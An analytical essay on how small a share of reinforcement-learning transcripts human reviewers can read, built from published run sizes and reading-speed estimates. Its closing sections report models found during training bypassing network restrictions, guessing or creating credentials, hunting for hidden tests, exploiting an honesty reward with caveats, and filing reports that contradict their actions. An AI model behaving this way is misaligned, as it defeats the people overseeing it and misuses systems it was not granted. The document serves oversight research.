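In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple length-based reward on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model could write up to 16,000 tokens but earned a reward only for correct answers of 4,000 tokens or fewer. Mean length fell quickly, in one example from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000, then levelled off while accuracy continued to change. A person could read three times as many transcripts per hour at 2,000 tokens as at 6,000.

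The reductions in length were smaller when Wu and colleagues applied their refined method to seven models from the Qwen3 family. On a competition mathematics test, outputs became 15% to 47% shorter. The largest thinking model still averaged 14,800 tokens, down from 17,300. Average accuracy stayed the same or improved for all seven models, but three became less likely to get at least one right answer in eight attempts.

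Training can make a model's typical reasoning transcript shorter while making its long ones longer. *BoundaryEvo* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model whose median reasoning length on one mathematics test fell from 36,900 tokens to 17,400 after training. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the median also fell, but the 90th percentile rose.

Penalising length can also make a model stop reasoning. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the program ignored wrong answers and penalised correct ones that were too long. After about 400 steps, output length collapsed and the model stopped reasoning. Its transcripts would have been quick to read, but they no longer contained the working that could show how it reached its answers.

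## Episode counts and transcript lengths in agentic runs

In a mathematics run, the model writes almost everything in a transcript except the question. An agent's transcript also contains whatever its tools return, such as file contents, test results, web pages or error messages. Some agents delegate parts of a task to sub-agents, which are separate sessions of the model with their own instructions and records.

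Most published agentic runs have far fewer episodes than the largest mathematics runs, but their episodes can be many times longer. The longest episodes also branch, which makes it hard to define what counts as reading one in full.

### Why tool results count as reading

Training programs usually exclude tool results from the update because the model didn't write them. Some length statistics also exclude them, such as the 49-token average for Zhou and colleagues' search model.

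A reader who skipped the tool results would often be unable to tell whether the model was right. *ToolAnchor* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) prints much of a failed 93-step attempt in which the model had to trace a game character in a green hood to its studio and to a virtual-reality game from 2017. Near the end, the model wrote that the website SteamSpy appeared to list a game called VR Squash 2017 under the studio Con Artist Games. The search result is a fragment of a list of all the year's games, and the two names belong to separate entries. The model wrote that "for the purpose of this puzzle maybe it's correct" and gave its answer.

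The last few steps wouldn't explain the failure either. When Liu and colleagues used another AI model to find the turning point, it chose step 4, where the agent had dismissed image search results as too generic.

Sometimes the score misses the error as well. *Interlock* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically generated office tasks, describes an agent that had to complete a payroll using 26 files. An AI judge passed the work on all 29 criteria. The researchers then checked the files and found that the agent had taxed a payment at 19.5%, although the task's rules required 22%. A reader needs both the agent's output and the rule to find that mistake.

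In Hao and colleagues' data, the models wrote perhaps a fifth of the transcript text on average. Each of two models was fine-tuned on 8,957 of its own successful attempts. Each set contained about 154 million tokens of the model's reasoning, replies and tool calls, or about 17,200 per attempt (derived). The mean transcript in the wider pool of attempts had 84,293 tokens. The estimate is rough because successful attempts may differ in length from the rest.

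### Episode counts in research-scale runs

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent plans trips by searching a local database. Their default recipe uses 1,000 tasks × 8 attempts × 5 passes = 40,000 episodes (derived). Each episode has a context, the text a model can take in at once, of up to 30,000 tokens. In one experiment, they compared four scoring rules at three model sizes, which makes 12 runs and 480,000 episodes.

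Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to research questions that involve images. Each step had 32 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and the reported model comes from step 25, so the run had at least 12,800 episodes (derived). The true number is higher because the 25 steps leave out an abandoned continuation. When training stalled, the team returned to the version saved at step 20 and continued with different settings. Tai and colleagues say they haven't added up the episodes from both continuations. An earlier ten-step comparison adds another 7,680 episodes, assuming it used the same batch size.

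The DR Tulu run was much larger. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long answers with citations:

- 32 tasks × 8 attempts = 256 episodes per step
- 256 episodes × 4,000 steps = 1,024,000 episodes (derived)

The reported number of passes supports this total. The program drew 128,000 tasks, counting repeats, and Shao and colleagues describe the run as 14.5 passes through the data. That implies about 8,800 distinct tasks, close to the roughly 9,000 they collected. The run took 70 days on 16 GPUs. More GPUs wouldn't have sped it up, because the search services limited how many requests the agents could make.

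Shao and colleagues also turned off the reward for good citations after step 650 and restored it at step 3,350. About two-thirds of the episodes therefore earned no reward for citations, and a reader who sampled episodes only from the first week or two could miss any effect of that change.

In *DeepRubric*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a similar agent of the same size for 140 steps, or about one pass over 8,864 tasks. Assuming 8 to 16 attempts per task, that is 71,000 to 142,000 episodes. The run took 750 GPU-hours, which Zhu and colleagues say is roughly 13 times fewer than DR Tulu needed. That implies about 9,750 GPU-hours for DR Tulu, but Shao and colleagues report about 27,000. The comparison is probably with a shorter version of the DR Tulu run, which would also have had fewer episodes.

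### ToolAnchor: 48,000 or 1.5 million

ToolAnchor's settings list the "number of rollouts" as 3,000, which could count attempts, tasks or rounds of generation. Each batch has 32 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts in total. In many papers a rollout is one attempt, but 3,000 attempts would fill fewer than six batches. If the setting counts tasks, one pass through the 3,000 tasks in the training data would be 48,000 episodes. If it counts rounds of generation, with one batch per round, the run had 1,536,000 episodes as configured.

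The model seems unlikely to have completed 1.5 million episodes on the eight GPUs that Liu and colleagues used. DR Tulu produced about 38 episodes per GPU-hour, and at that rate eight GPUs would need about 210 days. ToolAnchor's episodes were probably slower. They could last 100 turns, whereas DR Tulu allowed 10 tool calls, and ToolAnchor's starting model averaged about 38 tool calls per question in a test on image questions (derived). The comparison is loose because Liu and colleagues had newer chips and a different model. Still, 1.5 million looks like a configured maximum, similar to the planned total for the largest Tülu model, whose training stopped before reaching half of that total.

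### Two runs with very large models

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QwenGyre*, describe Alibaba's software for training agents on tasks that take hours. They used it to train the company's flagship model, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, to build whole software projects from written descriptions. The run had 48 steps, with 32 tasks per step and 16 attempts at each task, for a total of 24,576 episodes (derived). Each episode had about 700,000 tokens.

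The count of 24,576 episodes may be too high. Wang and colleagues report that the 48 steps took 75.4 hours and that the system had a total concurrency limit of 384. If that means 384 episodes at a time, the episodes lasted at most 71 minutes on average. But a smaller Qwen model averaged 1.93 hours on the same kind of task, and the larger model had many more tasks that took at least four hours. At 1.93 hours each, only about 15,000 episodes would fit. The limit may instead apply to each of the four groups of machines, or to simultaneous calls to the model, and in either case 24,576 episodes would be possible.

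Wang and colleagues also repeated the 48 steps with two other scheduling methods. If all three runs used the same settings, they had about 74,000 episodes in total.

The other example at this scale is RadixArk's test run, with its 6,400 episodes.

### Measured lengths

The best data on the length of agent transcripts come from Hao and colleagues. They had two Qwen models each attempt 3,278 office tasks five times, then measured the length of the 32,370 attempts that ended normally. They used the same method to measure 24,497 published transcripts from ClawGym, an earlier collection of agent demonstrations.

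| Measure | Interlock mean | Interlock median | Interlock 95th percentile | ClawGym mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 84,293 | 74,385 | 171,549 | 14,940 |
| Model turns | 27.6 | 25 | 51 | 11.9 |
| Tool calls | 42.1 | 40 | 70 | 14.8 |

These transcripts come from attempts collected for supervised fine-tuning, not from a reinforcement learning run. The models didn't change while they produced the Interlock transcripts, so the figures can't show whether length grows with training. Hao and colleagues also kept only tasks that both models had solved at least once, so the hardest tasks are missing.

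The choice of tasks affects transcript length, since Interlock's transcripts were on average 5.6 times as long as ClawGym's. Within Interlock, tasks with more requirements tended to have longer transcripts, while the number of files supplied made almost no difference.

Interlock's transcript lengths also vary less than those of some reasoning runs. Its 95th percentile is 2.3 times the median, whereas in the production step that Zhang and colleagues analysed, even the 90th percentile was more than five times the median. A few very long transcripts are therefore less likely to make up most of the text in a random sample from Interlock.

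Most of the published lengths describe the demonstrations used before reinforcement learning, rather than the reinforcement learning runs themselves. The TravelPlanner demonstrations averaged 10,300 tokens and 9.2 tool calls. Long-MDR's averaged about 11,000 tokens (derived). DR Tulu's averaged about 3,900 words on questions from one of its main sources and 2,700 on questions from another.

Demonstrations may well be shorter than training episodes, especially when developers kept only successful ones, as Wu and colleagues did. In Long-MDR's training, wrong attempts used more tool calls on average than right ones at every step plotted. The mean number of calls also grew during the run, from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five, as Tai and colleagues raised the turn limit from 25 to 75.

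Token counts for agents can vary greatly with the counting method. An agent typically resends its history to the model with each call, so a count of everything the model processes includes the same text many times. Hao and colleagues count each message once, which is the right method for estimating reading time.

Wang and colleagues are less clear about whether they count repeated text. They define the token volume of very long episodes as including it, but their chart of lengths counts shared text once. The 700,000 figure fits the second method better. If it included repeated text, an episode with 300 model calls would average only about 2,300 tokens per call, far too little to fill the model's context, and these agents do fill it. What happens when the context is full determines the shape of the transcript.

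### When one episode has ten transcripts

A harness is the program that runs an agent and its tools. When the context fills up, the harness usually performs compaction, in which it prompts the model to summarise its work, then starts a new context with the summary in place of the old messages. A harness can also start sub-agents with separate contexts, and restart them if they fail. The QwenGyre runs used Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness.

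The record of such an episode is a tree. It branches wherever the same history continues in two ways, and each path from the root to the end of a branch is a possible training trajectory.

Wang and colleagues examine one episode in detail. The agent was building a Python analytics package from a written description. It made 636 calls to the model and left 1,347 distinct messages on ten paths:

- The main agent produced two working paths and one summary.
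- The sub-agents produced six working paths and one summary.

The longest path had 293 messages, or 22% of the episode's total. Reading all ten paths separately would mean reading 1,716 messages, including repeats, because some paths share their opening.

Reading only one path, or one good result, could also mislead the reader. One sub-agent was interrupted and stopped partway through its part of the package. A later test run reported 259 passes and one skip, but another check showed that four components were missing. The main agent then started a new sub-agent to redo the interrupted work. The main agent's last recorded path ends with it delegating work again, so even the end of the main transcript doesn't show a finished product.

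The training program doesn't use every path either. By default, it keeps at most five per episode, starting with the main agent's working paths, then its summaries, then the sub-agents' working paths, then their summaries. In this episode, it would keep all three of the main agent's paths and two of the sub-agents' six working paths (derived). The other five paths would affect the update only through text they share with the selected ones.

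In a test with the smaller Qwen model, keeping five paths gave about the same training scores as keeping all of them and cut the main training computation by a quarter. Keeping only the main path gave lower scores. Developers therefore have a reason to drop many paths from training, even though those paths are still part of what the agent did.

This makes the share read ambiguous. At five paths per episode, the 24,576 episodes could yield 122,880 training trajectories. A team that read one path from each of 246 episodes could report looking at 1% of episodes or reading 0.2% of training trajectories. If an episode counts as read only when its whole transcript has been read, the team might have read none.

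### Fewer episodes, but as much text

| Run | Model size | Steps | Episodes | Length of an episode | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner recipe | 1.5–7B | – | 40,000 | Up to 30,000 tokens | Derived |
| Long-MDR | 9B | 25 | At least 12,800 | Context of up to 128,000 tokens | Derived |
| DR Tulu | 8B | 4,000 | 1,024,000 | Up to 16,384 tokens after the prompt | Derived |
| DeepRubric | 8B | 140 | 71,000–142,000 | – | Assumed (attempts) |
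| ToolAnchor | 30B | Up to 3,000 | 48,000 to 1.5 million | Up to 100 turns | Assumed (meaning of setting) |
| RadixArk test run | 744B | 100 | 6,400 | Up to 65,536 tokens | Derived |
| QwenGyre, Qwen 3.8 | 2.4T | 48 | 24,576 | About 700,000 tokens | Derived |

R1-Zero had about 217 times as many episodes as the QwenGyre run, but only about two to three times as much text. At 700,000 tokens per episode, the QwenGyre run contains about 17 billion tokens (derived), compared with 27 to 53 billion for R1-Zero under the assumptions used earlier.

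DR Tulu's episode count is closer to those of the reasoning runs than to those of the other agentic runs. It had 42 times as many episodes as QwenGyre, but they were short enough that even if every one had reached the length limit, the run would contain about 17 billion tokens, the same as QwenGyre's. The TravelPlanner recipe would produce only about 0.4 billion tokens if its training episodes were as long as its demonstrations.

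### What the small runs can say about frontier training

The small runs are better evidence about what an agentic episode contains than about how many episodes a leading developer uses. Each run trains on a narrow set of tasks, and its length depends partly on the research group's budget. Some also start from a model that has already had a lot of training. For example, ToolAnchor started from Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent already trained with reinforcement learning on tool use, so its episode count covers only the latest stage.

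The best training recipe can also change with model size. Wu and colleagues found that their 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models succeeded most often when the scoring moved from partial credit to all-or-nothing during training, while the 7-billion-parameter model did best with partial credit throughout. If the best recipe changes between 3 and 7 billion parameters, a small run is weak evidence of how many steps a model hundreds of times larger would need.

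The QwenGyre and RadixArk runs avoid the problem of model size, but both come from reports on training software and were done to test that software. A run for a commercial model would probably last longer and cover more kinds of task, so these episode counts are closer to a minimum than to a typical figure.

Long episodes limit how many a run can include. At the speed Wang and colleagues report, their 192 machines would take nearly two years to match R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes. A developer with more machines could finish sooner, but the run would still produce about 3.7 trillion tokens, at least 70 times as much text as R1-Zero's run under the same assumptions.

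## How much a team could read

If ten people had read eight hours a day for as long as R1-Zero trained, they would have finished about 1,570 of its 5.3 million transcripts, or 0.03%. The estimate depends on reading speed, words per token and transcript length, all of which are uncertain. Plausible changes to them would change the share severalfold but leave it far below 1%.

### How fast people read

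The reading times below use Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute. According to Warren (2019), *Most comprehensive review to date finds the average person's reading speed...*, it comes from 190 studies from 1901 to 2019, with 17,887 participants aged 17 to 60. Averages in individual studies ran from just over 100 words a minute to nearly 400, and varied most in studies that used very short passages. Longer texts gave results closer to the overall average, which supports using it here because most transcripts are long. Using a popular older estimate, 300 words a minute, would cut every reading time by about a fifth.

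Reading speed varies a good deal from person to person. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate when Adults Read Short Texts*, timed 94 Dutch speakers on paragraphs about as difficult as newspaper articles. The mean was 252 words a minute, and the middle half of readers fell between 204 and 276. The slowest read 129 words a minute and the fastest 878. In a team of ten, most of these differences would average out.

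The purpose of reading matters more. According to Warren, Brysbaert included only studies in which people read for fun or comprehension, and left out those that required memorisation or posed other challenges. So 238 words a minute is how fast people read when they only have to follow a text, not check it for cheating or faulty reasoning.

A mathematics transcript printed in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the difference between reading a solution and checking it. The task is to find a positive integer n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square, m². The model rewrites the equation as (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289, lists the possible factor pairs, rejects 17 × 17 and concludes that n = 12. A person can read that passage in well under a minute, but has to do the algebra too to be sure that the list of pairs is complete and that 17 × 17 fails.

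Checking code is also slow. If a reviewer checks 200 lines an hour and each line has ten tokens, the reviewer covers 2,000 tokens an hour. Both inputs are assumptions, chosen as round figures for careful review. A person reading prose at 238 words a minute, with three-quarters of a word per token, covers about 19,000 tokens an hour, nearly ten times as many.

### Why words per token is unreliable

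The ratio of three-quarters is OpenAI's rule of thumb for English. It works poorly for formulas, code and tool results, partly because it isn't clear what counts as a word in them.

In the same mathematics transcript, the model repeatedly writes the expression `\sqrt{(2k - 1)^2 + a_k^2}`. This is five words if split at the spaces, but 13 if read aloud as "the square root of two k minus one squared plus a k squared". The expression probably takes a dozen or more tokens, so the ratio of words to tokens is under a half by the first count and close to one by the second.

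Tool results vary even more. A long file path or a web page's menu can use many tokens, but a reader can pass over it at a glance. A payroll table also has few words, but any of its numbers could reveal the agent's mistake.

The team would also need people who read both Chinese and English, because DeepSeek's training questions were in one or the other and R1-Zero sometimes mixed the two within a single chain of reasoning. A ratio for English is of little use for Chinese text, which doesn't separate words with spaces.

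Some transcripts are easier to read than their length suggests because much of the content is repeated. In a coding example from *DeepSeek-R1*, the model works out a small Python class in fragments, describes its approach, prints the whole class and then explains each method again. Someone who followed the first version could skim the rest.

Errors in the words-per-token ratio and in the reading speed can also partly cancel. If code has half a word per token and each word takes twice as long to read, a reader covers 238 tokens a minute, about a quarter fewer than the 317 under the standard assumptions.

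### R1-Zero, worked in full

DeepSeek published no overall mean length for R1-Zero's outputs, so the calculation assumes 8,000 tokens, which lies between the 5,000 and 10,000 used earlier.

- 8,000 tokens × 0.75 = 6,000 words
- 6,000 words ÷ 238 words a minute = about 25 minutes per transcript
- 5,324,800 transcripts × 25.2 minutes = about 2.2 million hours

If a full-time reader manages six hours a day for 250 working days, or 1,500 hours a year, one person would need about 1,500 years to read the whole run.

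The run lasted about 198 hours, or eight and a quarter days. Ten people reading eight hours a day, weekends included, would have had 660 hours in total, enough to read the 1,570 transcripts. In each hour of training, the model wrote text that would take one person about 11,300 hours to read. Reading all of it as it was written would have required about 34,000 people working eight hours a day.

Fifteen people would need a year to read 1% of the transcripts, or about 53,000. A hundred people would read about 357,000 in a year, or 7%. Their findings could inform decisions about a later model, but would come far too late to change a run that lasted nine days.

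### One agent transcript can take a working day

The office-task transcripts that Hao and colleagues measured averaged 84,293 tokens, or about 63,000 words. A transcript of that length would take 4 hours and 26 minutes to read, so a person could finish fewer than two in an eight-hour day. A transcript at the 95th percentile would take nine hours. Without the tool results, it might take about an hour.

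Those transcripts came from attempts collected for fine-tuning. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports lengths from reinforcement learning itself. Over the first 46 updates of its GRPO run, an agent's transcripts averaged 32,212 tokens and 52 turns, or about 1 hour and 41 minutes of reading each. Failed attempts averaged about 35,000 tokens and successful ones about 24,600. Together, the three averages imply that about 27% of attempts succeeded (derived), so a team that read only the successes would spend less time on each transcript but miss most of the run.

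Another large collection falls between these two. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes about 100,000 fine-tuning transcripts that average 45,000 tokens, or 2 hours and 22 minutes of reading each. The average ranges from 3,000 tokens for following instructions to 48,000 for coding and engineering. The paper mentions "human review" of all this data. Reading every transcript in full would have taken about 236,000 hours, or 158 person-years, so the review was presumably much less thorough.

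Alibaba's QwenGyre run is the extreme case. A 700,000-token episode would take one person almost 37 hours to read. Ten people reading eight hours a day during the 75-hour run would have finished about seven of its 24,576 episodes.

### Shares by run and reading budget

The table below applies the same conversion to eight runs with three reading budgets. The smallest is 660 hours, the time ten people would have had to read during R1-Zero's run. The other two are 15,000 hours (ten people reading for a year) and 150,000 hours (a hundred people reading for a year).

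*Agent-as-Tool* (2025) trained a question-answering model for 60 steps, with 3 tasks per step and 12 attempts at each, for a reported total of 2,160 episodes. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for command-line agents, specifies 500 steps with 8 tasks per step and 32 attempts at each, or 128,000 episodes (derived). The model probably generated more than that, because the program also filters out groups of attempts with identical scores.

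Only the QwenGyre length comes from the run itself. The other lengths are assumed or borrowed:

- For the two Tülu runs, 500 tokens is about a quarter of the 2,048-token limit. *Tülu 3* plots response length during training on grade-school mathematics, but that is only part of the training data.
- For the TravelPlanner recipe, 10,300 tokens is the average of the demonstrations that Wu and colleagues used before reinforcement learning.
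- For Tmax, 32,212 tokens is the measured average from *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*.
- For Olmo 3.1, 10,000 tokens is a low estimate, since its outputs averaged more than that.
- Agent-as-Tool has the same assumed length as R1-Zero, which is probably generous for short factual questions.

| Run | Episodes | Mean tokens | One transcript | Whole run, hours | 660 hours | 15,000 hours | 150,000 hours |
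|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-as-Tool | 2,160 | 8,000 | 25 min | 910 | 73% | All | All |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 100,000 | 500 | 1.6 min | 2,600 | 25% | All | All |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 400,000 | 500 | 1.6 min | 10,500 | 6% | All | All |
| TravelPlanner recipe | 40,000 | 10,300 | 32 min | 21,600 | 3% | 69% | All |
| Tmax | 128,000 | 32,212 | 1 h 41 min | 217,000 | 0.3% | 7% | 69% |
| QwenGyre, Qwen 3.8 | 24,576 | 700,000 | 37 h | 904,000 | 0.07% | 1.7% | 17% |
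| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B, extension | 0.9–3.7 million | 10,000 | 32 min | 0.5–1.9 million | 0.03–0.14% | 0.8–3% | 8–31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5,324,800 | 8,000 | 25 min | 2.2 million | 0.03% | 0.7% | 7% |

The larger Tülu run had 16 times as many episodes as QwenGyre's run, but reading them all would take about 1/86 as long. With 660 hours, a team could read about 25,000 transcripts from either Tülu run, or 18 from QwenGyre's.

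A slow run gives people more time to read. DR Tulu's training lasted 70 days, so a team of ten would have had a combined 5,600 hours. If its episodes were as long as the demonstrations in its longer set, about 3,900 words each, the team could have read about 2% of the million episodes during training. The smaller Tülu run took only 65 hours, but the same team could have read about 8% of its episodes.

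### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for R1-Zero. The last column gives the share of transcripts that a hundred people could read in a year.

| Assumption changed | One transcript | Whole run, million hours | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 min | 2.2 | 6.7% |
| Mean length 4,000 tokens | 13 min | 1.1 | 13% |
| Mean length 16,000 tokens | 50 min | 4.5 | 3.4% |
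| 276 words a minute | 22 min | 1.9 | 7.8% |
| 204 words a minute | 29 min | 2.6 | 5.7% |
| Half a word per token | 17 min | 1.5 | 10% |
| 119 words a minute (half speed) | 50 min | 4.5 | 3.4% |
| Careful checking, 2,000 tokens an hour | 4 h | 21 | 0.7% |
| First and last 500 tokens only | 3 min | 0.3 | 54% (opened, not read in full) |

Differences between ordinary readers hardly change the share of episodes a team can read. Mean episode length matters more, since going from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens cuts the share to a quarter of what it was. The reader's purpose matters most. Compared with ordinary reading, careful checking takes almost ten times as long, and looking only at the start and end takes an eighth of the time.

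Nobody would check a whole transcript as closely as a reviewer checks code. If a fifth of the text needed checking that closely and people could read the rest at the ordinary speed, the average transcript would take 68 minutes and the share the team could read would fall to about 2.5%. That figure may be more realistic for people judging whether the reasoning is sound.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, calls reading every transcript in a large dataset "impractical". It suggests reading some transcripts in full and looking at only the start and end of others to cover more of them.

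For R1-Zero, skimming raises the share of transcripts opened from 7% to 54%, but the share of text read stays the same because readers see only an eighth of each transcript. The gap between the share opened and the share read is much larger for agents. Ten people could read the first and last 500 tokens of every QwenGyre episode in about 16 eight-hour days, but that would cover only about 0.14% of the text.

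Someone who skims a transcript can also miss where the attempt went wrong. Tai and colleagues found that when they gave a weak research agent a large budget of tool calls from the start, its attempts often ended with many low-quality actions after it had lost the right direction. A reader can tell from the end of such a transcript that the agent was lost, but the mistake may be many turns earlier.

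Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading only a few turns on either side of a moment of interest, for example five before and five after. A person or program has to find that moment first. For the agent with 52 turns, 11 average turns would contain about 6,800 tokens and take 21 minutes to read, compared with 1 hour and 41 minutes for the whole transcript. In the office tasks, where each turn has about 3,000 tokens, 11 turns would take about 1 hour and 46 minutes.

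Even under favourable assumptions, a team reading during the run could read only a small share of the transcripts. With a mean length of 4,000 tokens, half a word per token and 276 words a minute, ten people would finish about 5,500 of R1-Zero's transcripts in a combined 660 hours, or 0.1%. If they read only the first and last 500 tokens of each transcript, at the ordinary speed, they would get through excerpts from 0.24% of them.

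For some runs, the episode count is more uncertain than anything about the readers. The two possible counts for Liu and colleagues' ToolAnchor run differ by a factor of 32, so the reading time would too. No change in the table affects reading time that much.

### Runs that people could mostly read

Some reinforcement learning runs are small enough for one person to read every episode. At 8,000 tokens per transcript, one person could read all of Agent-as-Tool's episodes in about 23 forty-hour weeks. At 2,000 tokens, which may be closer to the actual length, it would take less than six weeks.

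One person reading for 1,500 hours a year would need less than two years to read the smaller Tülu run and about seven to read the larger one. These figures depend heavily on the assumed length of 500 tokens per response. If every response had reached the limit, the smaller run would take about seven years and the larger one 29. Even then, a team of ten could read all of the smaller run within a year, but only about a third of the larger one.

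RadixArk's test run used a very large model, but ten people could still read all 6,400 of its episodes in a year if the episodes averaged no more than about 44,600 tokens. Ten people would need at least half a year to read Long-MDR's 12,800 or more episodes if those were as long as its demonstrations, and they were probably longer.

Reading one run of the TravelPlanner recipe would take about 14 person-years, which is near the upper end of what a small team could manage. Wu and colleagues compared 12 runs, which would take about 173 person-years to read if each were as long as that one.

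## What developers say people read

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its staff read hundreds of transcripts when assessing one recent model and "hundreds or thousands" when assessing another. Ten people could have read about 1,570 transcripts during R1-Zero's run. In Anthropic's assessments, AI models screened far more transcripts than staff read, including several hundred thousand from training for one of the two models.

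Neither count is enough to calculate the share of episodes read, because both may combine transcripts from training and tests, and Anthropic's reviews of training don't give the number of episodes in the run. Anthropic is also only one closed developer, and others may read more or less.

### Mythos Preview: reading summaries

A system card is the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's 2025 cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have sections on the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a "training data review".

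Anthropic reports in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview that it manually inspected "hundreds or thousands of transcripts", screened "a significant fraction" of training transcripts by machine, and used many hundreds of hours of expert time.

For the screening, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of training. Software using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers then reviewed the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

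Someone who reads only a summary can't see what the summariser left out of the transcript. Anthropic doesn't report how many summaries its researchers read, or how often a summary led them to open the transcript.

The experts' hours limit how many transcripts they could have read in full. If they had 500 hours and spent all of them reading, they could have finished about 1,190 transcripts of 8,000 tokens each, or about 300 of the 32,212-token agent transcripts used in the earlier reading-time estimates. But their hours covered the whole assessment, not just reading. If people inspected thousands of transcripts, they must have skimmed most of them, unless the transcripts were short.

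The two descriptions of the screening also suggest how large the run was. If both refer to the same transcripts, and if "significant fraction" means 5% to 20% and "several hundred thousand" means 300,000, the run had between 1.5 and 6 million episodes. R1-Zero's 5.3 million is within that range. But this estimate is guesswork because both phrases are vague. If the fraction was 1%, the run had 30 million episodes.

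### Reviewing environments

Anthropic's staff also review training environments, each of which can produce many episodes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes an automated review of all environments before and during training runs. When the software flags an environment, a person decides whether the problem is real.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for roughly a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Anthropic returned the flagged environments to training only after fixing them.

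In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts the reviewers read to make these decisions.

Two months before the freeze, Anthropic had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and went back to a version saved before the model learned these habits.

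Both habits were visible in the text, so a reader might have recognised them from a few transcripts. But a run can produce many episodes before anyone acts. At R1-Zero's average pace, three days of training would produce about 1.9 million (derived).

### Mythos 5.1: hundreds read by people

Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In their September 2026 card, Anthropic says experts manually reviewed "hundreds of transcripts", alongside extensive review with AI models and screening of training episodes. The whole assessment took "many person-days of expert time".

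That sounds like less reading than for Mythos Preview, but the wording is too vague to show a decline. The experts' transcripts were "sampled by a variety of means", and the assessment also generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, so the number of training transcripts that people read could be well below the total.

Anthropic also doesn't report sample sizes for the machine screening. To look for successful cheating, it sampled episodes at every training step and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge them. The judge found rewarded cheating in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes on a large family of coding environments. Anthropic calls this "significantly below" the rates for earlier models, which ranged from 0.12% to 0.44%.

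If "significantly" has its statistical meaning, the sample must have been fairly large. With n independent episodes from each model, distinguishing 0.06% from 0.12% at the usual 95% confidence level requires:

1.96 × √((0.0006 + 0.0012) ÷ n) < 0.0006

This gives a sample size of at least about 19,000 (derived), far more than the hundreds of transcripts that people reviewed. The sample may have been much larger.

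### Behaviour rates during training

The table shows how often Anthropic's screening flagged certain behaviours during training. The last column, derived from these rates, gives the average number of randomly chosen transcripts a person would have to read to find one case.

| Model | Behaviour | Share of episodes | Transcripts per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Gaining access that its environment had blocked | 0.2% | 500 |
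| Mythos Preview | Trying to get around network restrictions | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| Mythos Preview | Succeeding in getting around them | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Looking outside the task's materials for answers or hidden tests | about 20% | 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Earning reward by doing so | 0.06% | 1,700 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Giving a final report that contradicts what it did | 0.18% | 560 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Using or seeking credentials it should not have | 0.43% | 230 |

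The rates depend on how accurate the screening was and on which environments it covered, so the two models' rates aren't directly comparable. For false reports and credential misuse, Anthropic's classifiers flagged only clear-cut cases, so the true rates may be higher.

A reader of 300 random Mythos 5.1 transcripts would expect to see about 60 attempts to find answers outside the task. A reader of 300 Mythos Preview transcripts would have only a 3% chance of seeing a successful network bypass, in which the model reached the internet and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on the task. Anthropic called this behaviour "highly concerning", although in every case it observed, the model used the access only to complete its task.

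Other behaviours are so common that a few transcripts would reveal them. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, most long agentic coding episodes included reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. Machine ratings showed that the rate stayed fairly constant throughout training, which would be hard to learn from reading a few hundred transcripts. In environments related to alignment, where Anthropic considers such reasoning more worrying, the rate was around 5% at the end of training.

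### Credential guessing

Manual reading led to one of the more important findings in the Mythos 5.1 card. In some training tasks, the model had to use a computer through its graphical interface and reached a login screen, but the prompt didn't contain the right credentials. Getting past the screen could earn more reward, so the model had an incentive to guess common combinations such as "admin" and "admin123". In more extreme cases, it created new API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service.

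Anthropic's staff noticed the problem through manual review relatively early in the run, while they were improving their detection of reward hacking. Classifiers had difficulty with these environments because the tasks were complex and it was often unclear what should count as a hack. For example, a model without access to a command line might find a way to run code through the browser.

Checks before training had also missed the problem. Anthropic had tested the environments with older models too weak to find some of the hacks, and hadn't rechecked older environments after improving its tests.

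To see whether the behaviour generalised, Anthropic built an evaluation from environments that hadn't shown the problem in training. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess credentials in every attempt and took more serious measures in around 20%. All the other production Claude models tested also guessed every time. The evaluation therefore doesn't show how much Mythos 5.1 learned from these tasks, especially since earlier models may have trained on similar ones.

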